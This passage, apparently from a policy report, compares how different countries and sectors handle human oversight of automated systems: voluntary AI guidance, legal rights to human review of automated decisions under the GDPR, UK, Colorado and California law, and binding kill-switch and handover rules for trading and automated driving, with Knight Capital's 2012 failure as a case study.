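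Dayos, a business-software company, applied much of this guidance to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

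This sensibly extends PDPC's matrix and gives staff a reason to stay in practice on the harder requests. But Dayos also retired its old ticketing software, and IMDA's case study does not describe how the company would handle the other 60% if the agent failed.

### What NIST recommends to US companies

The main US guidance for companies is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for under each.

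Manage 2.4 is the outcome closest to a stop function. An organisation should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so should know it is their job. For the benefits agency, superseding the fraud model could mean replacing it with the old rules. Disengaging it could mean letting it score claims but not suspend payments, and deactivating it would mean turning it off.

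Because Manage 2.4 is tied to intended use, it would not clearly apply to a model that suspends payments exactly as its designers intended, even if families lost their homes as a result. Other outcomes in the framework deal with harm more generally.

NIST's Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unidentified risks. Manage 4.1 calls for monitoring plans that include override, incident response and recovery, and Manage 4.3 calls for tracking errors and telling the people affected. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems, which would help a customer whose vendor suddenly withdrew a model. A companion playbook suggests reviewing plans for backup systems to keep the organisation operating. A company that did all this would have a better fallback plan than the EU AI Act requires.

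None of these outcomes binds a company by itself. Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework, and NIST does not regulate, inspect or fine companies. A company can adopt Manage 4.3 and ignore Manage 2.4. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That revision would not affect the outcomes on stopping a system. Prabhakar and colleagues still described the framework as voluntary in August 2026.

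### Japan, India, the UK and Australia

These four countries are less specific than Singapore about how people should control AI, although Australia's latest guidance comes close.

| Country | Main texts for business | Advice on human control | Who or what can back it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) and AI Guidelines for Business (2024, since revised) | Consider human judgement at suitable points, and guard against over-reliance | Government guidance, information requests and public disclosure |
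| India | AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | Human oversight, as part of a "people first" principle | Existing laws and sector regulators |
| UK | Five principles in a 2023 white paper | A way to contest harmful outcomes | Existing regulators, within their own powers |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025) | Points at which people can pause, override or shut down a system | Existing laws |

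Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require overrides or stop functions. Under the Act, businesses are expected to cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Business guidelines from the economy and communications ministries advise companies to consider bringing in human judgement at an appropriate time rather than leaving a decision to AI alone. A company that disregards this advice may receive official guidance or bad publicity, which could matter much more to a well-known brand than to an obscure vendor.

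India's guidelines come from a committee that the electronics and IT ministry set up. The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law for now. It set out seven principles and proposed new bodies to coordinate policy. The guidelines treat loss of control over AI as a risk and favour human oversight at critical points, but they don't specify how a company should design a stop function.

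The UK's five principles are safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply them within their own sectors, but gave them no new statutory duty to do so. None of the principles mentions an override or a fallback plan. The closest is contestability, which means a person should be able to challenge a harmful decision, but this helps only after the decision and only if the person complains. UK data-protection law separately gives people some rights over automated decisions.

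Australia nearly adopted binding rules instead of relying on guidance. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, one of which would have required human control or intervention. At the same time, it published a voluntary standard with much the same content so that companies could prepare. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the standard with shorter guidance on six practices, the last of which is to maintain human control. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails in favour of existing laws.

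Australia's 2025 guidance kept more of the proposal's content than of the plan to enforce it. It advises businesses to build in points where people can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system, and to maintain other ways of performing critical functions if the system malfunctions or reaches the end of its life. For the supermarket chain with the recruitment tool, the guidance is clearer than Article 26 of the EU Act about what to do after stopping the system. In Australia, however, the chain could ignore that advice without breaking any AI-specific rule.

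### How advice acquires force

Governments can require vendors to follow their guidance as a condition of sale, as the US does by including its minimum practices for high-impact AI in federal contracts. This affects only the products the government buys, unless the vendor finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same product.

Private customers can do something similar. IMDA advises companies that buy agents to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to look for another supplier or limit the agent's use if the product lacks adequate controls. Few such contracts are public, but Microsoft added AI requirements to its standard terms for suppliers in 2024. It asks some suppliers of AI for sensitive uses to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

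A company may also seek certification to reassure customers. Anthropic, for instance, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the company's management processes, so it is weak evidence that a particular stop button works. Singapore is trying to make independent tests of AI applications easier to buy. AsiaOne reports that a foundation accredited five testing firms in October 2026, each for specific competencies and for one year. The programme does not certify the AI systems these firms test.

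A sector regulator has more power over the companies it supervises. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The guidelines cover every AI technology and take effect on 7 October 2027. Institutions can phase in the changes and match them to their own risks.

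Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's overall risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. Banks will therefore probably write these expectations into their vendor contracts. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

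Some laws reward companies for following a named framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Act does not require an override, but the defence gives companies a reason to work towards NIST's outcomes. Such rewards may not last. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a similar defence, but Chee reports that the state has since repealed the Act and replaced it with a more limited law.

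### Is guidance enough?

The UK government argued in its 2023 white paper that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly to changes in the technology. Singapore's government takes a similar view. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) quotes Teo as calling for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach" that leaves room for innovation.

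The dates support the argument about speed. IMDA revised its advice on agents within four months, while the EU's standard on human oversight is still a draft. IMDA also advises on approval requests, including how long they should be, which supports Prabhakar and colleagues' point about the detail of Singapore's guidance.

But Prabhakar and colleagues also object that a company can ignore guidance without a penalty. The UK's approach also depends on existing regulators, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated. A British bank that neglected its overrides might hear from a financial regulator, while a supermarket that neglected those in its recruitment tool might not hear from anyone until an applicant complained.

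Uptake is also uneven, and companies are poor judges of their own uptake. In the *Responsible AI Index 2024*, a survey of Australian businesses, 78% of respondents believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but the survey's measures supported that belief in only 29% of cases. The survey came before Australia's current guidance, though voluntary AI ethics principles had been in place since 2019. IMDA's case studies are not a reliable measure of uptake, because they come from companies that volunteered to describe their own good practice.

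The objections are strongest where the people at risk are not the company's customers. A bank loses money when its payment agent goes wrong, so good advice may be all it needs. A supermarket loses almost nothing when it rejects a job applicant, so it has little reason to pay for careful reviewers unless the law requires it to.

Singapore's government is considering tighter rules for the riskiest AI systems, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament in November that the government was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners. The government does not appear to have decided whether any of them will be binding.

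## When can a person demand that a human review an automated decision?

A job applicant rejected by the supermarket chain's software cannot enforce voluntary AI guidance, but data-protection law may let her demand that a person review her case. Unlike an override, this review happens only if she asks for it, usually after the decision, so she first has to find out that software was involved.

In the EU and the UK, the right to human review depends mainly on whether the decision was fully automated. From January 2027, Colorado will also cover decisions that people make with a tool's help, but only where review is "commercially reasonable". Brazil's law guarantees a review, but doesn't require a human to carry it out.

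### What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them, such as the loss of a benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

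An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

An organisation that bases an automated decision on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law sets the safeguards. For example, if a housing-benefit agency suspended payments automatically under a national statute, a claimant's right to a human reviewer would depend on that statute.

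Suppose the supermarket's tool scores an applicant 38, two points below the automatic cut-off, and no recruiter sees her application. The chain would probably argue that automation was necessary because it had too many applications to read. EU data-protection authorities have accepted in their guidelines that this can be true when an employer receives tens of thousands. The applicant could then demand human intervention, and the chain would have one month to respond, or up to three if the request was complex. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the result.

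She can also complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation for any damage. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's maximum for oversight failures. These rules already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many organisations buy a score from another company and make the decision themselves. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023.

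A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reference agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left a gap, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the lender, which had not calculated it, could not. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if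 nobody objects.

A scoring company in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions for the scoring itself. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also offer human intervention. But national courts must judge how heavily a lender relies on a score. SCHUFA responded that its customers found the score important but not usually decisive on its own. The ruling would not apply to a score if the lender really weighs other evidence, though adding a box for "other factors" should not be enough.

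The court later strengthened the right to an explanation in a February 2025 decision about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interests against the customer's. Without such an account, a person asking for human review may not know which fact to dispute.

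### When human involvement is only symbolic

An employer can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this on 4 April 2023 in its rulings on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal after its systems indicated fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the evidence and made the decisions, but a court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, so it had not proved that they exercised real judgement. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions.

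The Ola case concerned less visible decisions. Ola used a fraud probability score and a profile of each driver's earnings to allocate work. The court treated these as part of automated decision-making too and ordered Ola to explain them. A driver who gets fewer good trips because of a score may never be notified of a decision, so without this information he would have little chance of contesting it.

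The rulings put the burden of proof on the company because only the company knows what its reviewers did. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 now has good reason to record who reviewed a case, what they looked at and how often they disagreed with the system. The rulings help less when a competent employee examined someone's file and misjudged it. That decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 gives the person no right to a second reviewer.

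### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The proposal would have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The supermarket would no longer have needed to argue that it had too many applications to read. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

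Member states resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, reported that a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed it. The European Parliament must also agree to the law, so the governments' draft did not settle the matter. As of early December 2026, Article 22 does not appear to have changed.

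### The UK keeps the review and drops the ban

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they have a lawful basis for using the data. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data.

In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply whether the organisation relied on a contract, consent or a law. If a British council used a model to suspend housing benefit with no human involved, the claimant could ask for a person to intervene.

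The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the idea behind the Uber ruling into statute. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the scope of the right could change without a new Act of Parliament. They could exclude rubber-stamping, or accept a fairly light check as enough.

### South Korea, China and Brazil

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people rights over fully automated decisions since March 2024. A person can refuse a decision that significantly affects her rights or duties, unless the organisation relied on her consent, a law or a contract. She can also ask for an explanation or a review. Depending on the request, the organisation must withhold the decision, explain it or have a person reconsider it, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. It normally has 30 days to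 respond.

The supervision duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act does not give people a right to demand human review. The right in the country's data-protection law excludes automatic decisions that public authorities make under the general law on administration. A person challenging an automated housing-benefit decision might therefore have to use an ordinary administrative appeal.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on her rights and interests. She can also refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article has no exception for contracts or consent, so it looks broader than the GDPR. However, it does not require anyone to reconsider the case, so an applicant who refused an automatic loan rejection could end up with no decision at all. If the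 company turns down her request, she can sue.

As enacted in August 2018, Brazil's General Data Protection Law went further than either. Article 20 let people request review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions that affected their interests, including credit and employment profiles. A provisional measure removed those words in December 2018. Congress tried in 2019 to restore a human reviewer and let the regulator make allowances for an organisation's size, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, and Congress let the veto stand. His government argued that the clause would damage the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, and make credit harder to offer.

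Brazilian law still gives people a right to a review, but a bank could answer a request by running the application through a second model. This might correct a typing error in the applicant's income, but it is much less likely to help if the model lacks a category for the applicant's situation, which is when a person's judgement is most useful. The bank must still explain its criteria on request, and if it withholds them as trade secrets, the data-protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

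### What Colorado kept

Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a person who received an adverse decision involving a high-risk AI system could appeal, with human review if it was technically feasible. The Act also required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact.

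None of this took effect. The Colorado General Assembly postponed the act and replaced it in May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, leaving mainly notices and individual rights.

The right to human review survived in a more detailed form. A person can request a review after an adverse outcome in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits if an automated tool "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers many cases that Article 22 does not. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must tell the person what role the tool played and what rights they have.

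The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider relevant, available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to the output. But the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the 2024 act, the test was whether human review was possible. The new test also lets a company argue that review costs too much.

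The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make it harder for a company to refuse review as unreasonable, because the company would have to prove this with specific evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing, the rules would presume that review was reasonable. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and could not use an automated decision tool. The company would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 to answer it, and should suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible.

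Two examples in the draft show how much the depth of a review can vary. In one, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, but the tenant has proof that an investigation cleared her. The reviewer has to consider that proof. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly before confirming the refusal, which is little help to the customer if she thinks the threshold is unfair.

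The department revised the draft on 6 October, and the final rules may differ. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the revised version presumes a tool influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and the result was consistent with it. As Crenshaw says, the presumption would apply even to a manager who reached the same conclusion independently, but the company can rebut it by showing that the manager reviewed substantial information independently. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the tool influenced the manager.

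The law also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so claimants wrongly flagged by the housing-benefit model would probably have no right to review, even though public benefits are a covered area. EPIC, a US privacy group, criticises the law for exempting many industries and giving people no right to sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company generally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general takes action. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", so action over one refused review is unlikely.

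A lawsuit could also delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a court order in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against the 2024 act. The order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. It also applies to the replacement law. In late November, the privacy association IAPP still expected the law to take effect on 1 January.

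### California lets the business choose

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that they cover fewer systems than Colorado's law. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only if an automated tool makes a significant decision without human involvement.

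California defines human involvement in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it would fail this test, much as Uber's risk team failed the GDPR's in Amsterdam. If a business meets the standard, these rules don't require it to offer consumers an opt-out or a human appeal.

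A business covered by the rules must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal the decision to a reviewer who can overturn it. The business chooses which to offer, so a consumer who wants an appeal may find that she was entitled only to an opt-out she didn't notice.

The rules also exempt tools that businesses use solely to assess an applicant's ability to do a job, if the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The supermarket's tool might qualify, but it should lose the exemption once an update makes it discriminate against women returning from parental leave. A rejected applicant would probably not know about the update.

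### A check that workers cannot demand

California's No Robo Bosses Act instead requires human involvement before a dismissal. The governor vetoed an earlier version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), but signed the new one on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

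*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the employer does use the output, the worker receives a notice that a system was involved and that a human checked it, with a contact for questions. The worker can ask for a description of their own data but has no right to demand another review.

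Suppose the supermarket's software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for slow packing. A manager would have to check the recommendation even if the worker never complained, which protects people who do not know their rights. But the Act lets the manager corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner missed half her parcels, the packing records would support the dismissal, and the manager would discover the fault only by looking beyond those records.

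The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer would hardly notice. The burden of proof may matter more. Once the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Act does not cover hiring, and a union contract can waive it if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management.

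### The rights side by side

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer's power | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Authority to change the decision, under regulators' guidelines | One month, extendable by two | Complaint, court action, compensation; fines up to 4% of turnover |
| UK: 2025 Act | The same, without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention, which ministers can define further | One month, extendable by two | Complaint, court action, compensation; fines up to 4% of turnover |
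| South Korea: data law | Fully automated decision with a significant effect on rights or duties | Reconsideration by a person | 30 days, extendable | Complaint to the regulator; administrative fine |
| China: data law, Article 24 | Solely automated decision with a major influence on rights and interests | No reviewer specified; the person can refuse the decision | No fixed period in the law | Court action; regulator's penalties |
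| Brazil: data law, Article 20 | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | No human reviewer guaranteed | No fixed period in Article 20 | Complaint or court action |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | Approve, modify or override | 45 days in the August draft rules | Attorney general only; up to $20,000 per violation |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Significant decision without human involvement | Overturn the decision, if the business offers appeals | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | Enforcement by state authorities |
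| California No Robo Bosses Act, from July 2027 | Employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss; no request needed | Block use of an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate | Before the decision | Labor Commissioner or prosecutor; $500 per violation |

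## Which industries already had binding override and fallback rules?

Regulators of share trading, cars and machinery wrote binding rules on stopping automated systems before the EU or South Korea had a general AI law. Their rules settle details that general AI laws mostly leave open, such as how many seconds a driver has to take over, or which orders a trading firm must be able to cancel. They can be this exact largely because each covers a narrow activity. They are also exact because failures can do harm quickly. A faulty trading program can cripple a firm in under an hour, while data-protection law can allow a month for a human review.

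### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software, SMARS, traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

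SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop the child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would now send child orders endlessly if reactivated. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

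| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 messages before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly, but the eighth runs Power Peg. Senior staff see large positions building up. |
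| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff look for the fault while SMARS stays connected to the market. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then run Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders. |

By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault.

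People were watching throughout, but their main monitoring screen did not show the trading limits and lagged when volumes were high. The account collecting the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to any automatic control. At the average rate that morning, the unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have triggered almost at once. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

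Removing the new code was a kind of fallback because it returned the servers to the version that had worked the day before. This made things worse because the old version contained the fault, and the incoming orders now triggered it. A benefits agency that plans to return to its old rules when the fraud model fails faces a milder form of this risk and would benefit from running the old rules occasionally.

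Rehearsing a fallback plan also carries risks. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and one of its desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

### What a trading firm must be able to switch off

Knight Capital was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and firms had to start following in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. These controls must work before an order reaches the market, so they don't depend on someone noticing a problem.

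The rule lets each firm set the size of its limits and does not list a kill switch among its specific controls. After a failure at Knight, the SEC nevertheless found that the firm should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It based this finding on the rule's general duty to have reasonably designed controls and procedures.

A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The underlying review had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. Langer and colleagues describe this weakness of checklists in relation to the AI Act. Knight paid $12 million to settle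 the case, the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every trading venue it is connected to. The regulation, which has applied since January 2018, calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

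This power alone would not have saved Knight. Cancelling an unexecuted order does not reverse a completed trade, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders. Other articles address these problems. A firm must limit how many times a strategy can run before the system disables itself, and only a designated member of staff can switch it back on. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them.

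The regulation requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with the people who do. It does not reserve the switch for a particular rank. The firm's business continuity arrangements must include a policy on when to use it.

Those arrangements, under Article 14, are a fallback plan that must cover a range of possible failures, relocation to a backup site, staff training, and alternative ways to manage outstanding orders and positions when a system goes down. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, because a shutdown can itself do damage, for instance if a firm that other traders rely on for prices suddenly withdraws.

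Under the UK version of the rules, in the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), firms must set out clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. Every year, the firm reviews and tests its continuity arrangements and runs a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

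### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157 sets numerical limits for carmakers, whereas trading firms set most of their own limits. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane. It applies to roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. Before a vehicle type with such a system can be approved, the system must pass track and road tests and an inspection of its safety design.

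The text in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, the handover runs as follows:

1. The system issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It keeps driving, and cuts off any film or game on the car's own screens.
2. After four seconds at most, the warning gets stronger. It must now include a vibration or similar signal unless the car is stationary.
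3. If the driver still has not responded, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
4. The car slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The system aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver, or do so in a severe failure.
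5. The car stays where it is until someone moves it manually, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

At a constant 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the distances are considerable:

10 s × 36.1 m/s ≈ 361 m before braking

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m while braking

A car with an unresponsive driver would therefore travel about 524 metres in 19 seconds, unless the system had already slowed the car. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before reaching it.

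The ten seconds give the driver a fair chance to react before the car brakes. The regulation also specifies what happens if the driver does nothing, a default that general AI rules lack.

The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, followed by a transition demand within 15 seconds. The AI Act requires deployers to assign a competent overseer, but no comparable rule requires the software to check that the overseer is present.

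Drivers can override the system at any time by steering or braking, with thresholds to prevent accidental overrides. But the system may weaken or suppress an input that it detects would cause an imminent collision.

### A supervisor who is not in the car

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. In July 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The amendment replaced the driver with a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person and can deactivate the vehicle remotely and authorise manoeuvres for it.

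Suppose a lorry is blocking a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre, and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to allow it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the shuttle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition, which means standing still in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on.

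The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle without delay when its signals indicate that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers if it has stopped in a minimal risk condition. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone carries out these duties. The law does not expect the supervisor to watch every vehicle continuously, and it does not rely on the supervisor reacting within ten seconds. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

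Under Germany's rules, a person can order the machine to stop, and the machine must then bring itself to a safe stop. The equivalent for a benefits agency would be a supervisor who can switch off the fraud model from anywhere, and software that then automatically releases suspended payments.

### Wider UN rules with fewer numbers

In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules approved a regulation for automated driving in general, including cars without driver controls. Under the regulation, the system should drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer should run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

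The regulation, numbered 185, is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that it would take about a month to enter into force, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, though a country can still opt out.

A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries that use a different approval system, such as the US, and has less force. Each country that has signed the underlying agreement should start a national process to adopt the regulation, but can decline by explaining why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

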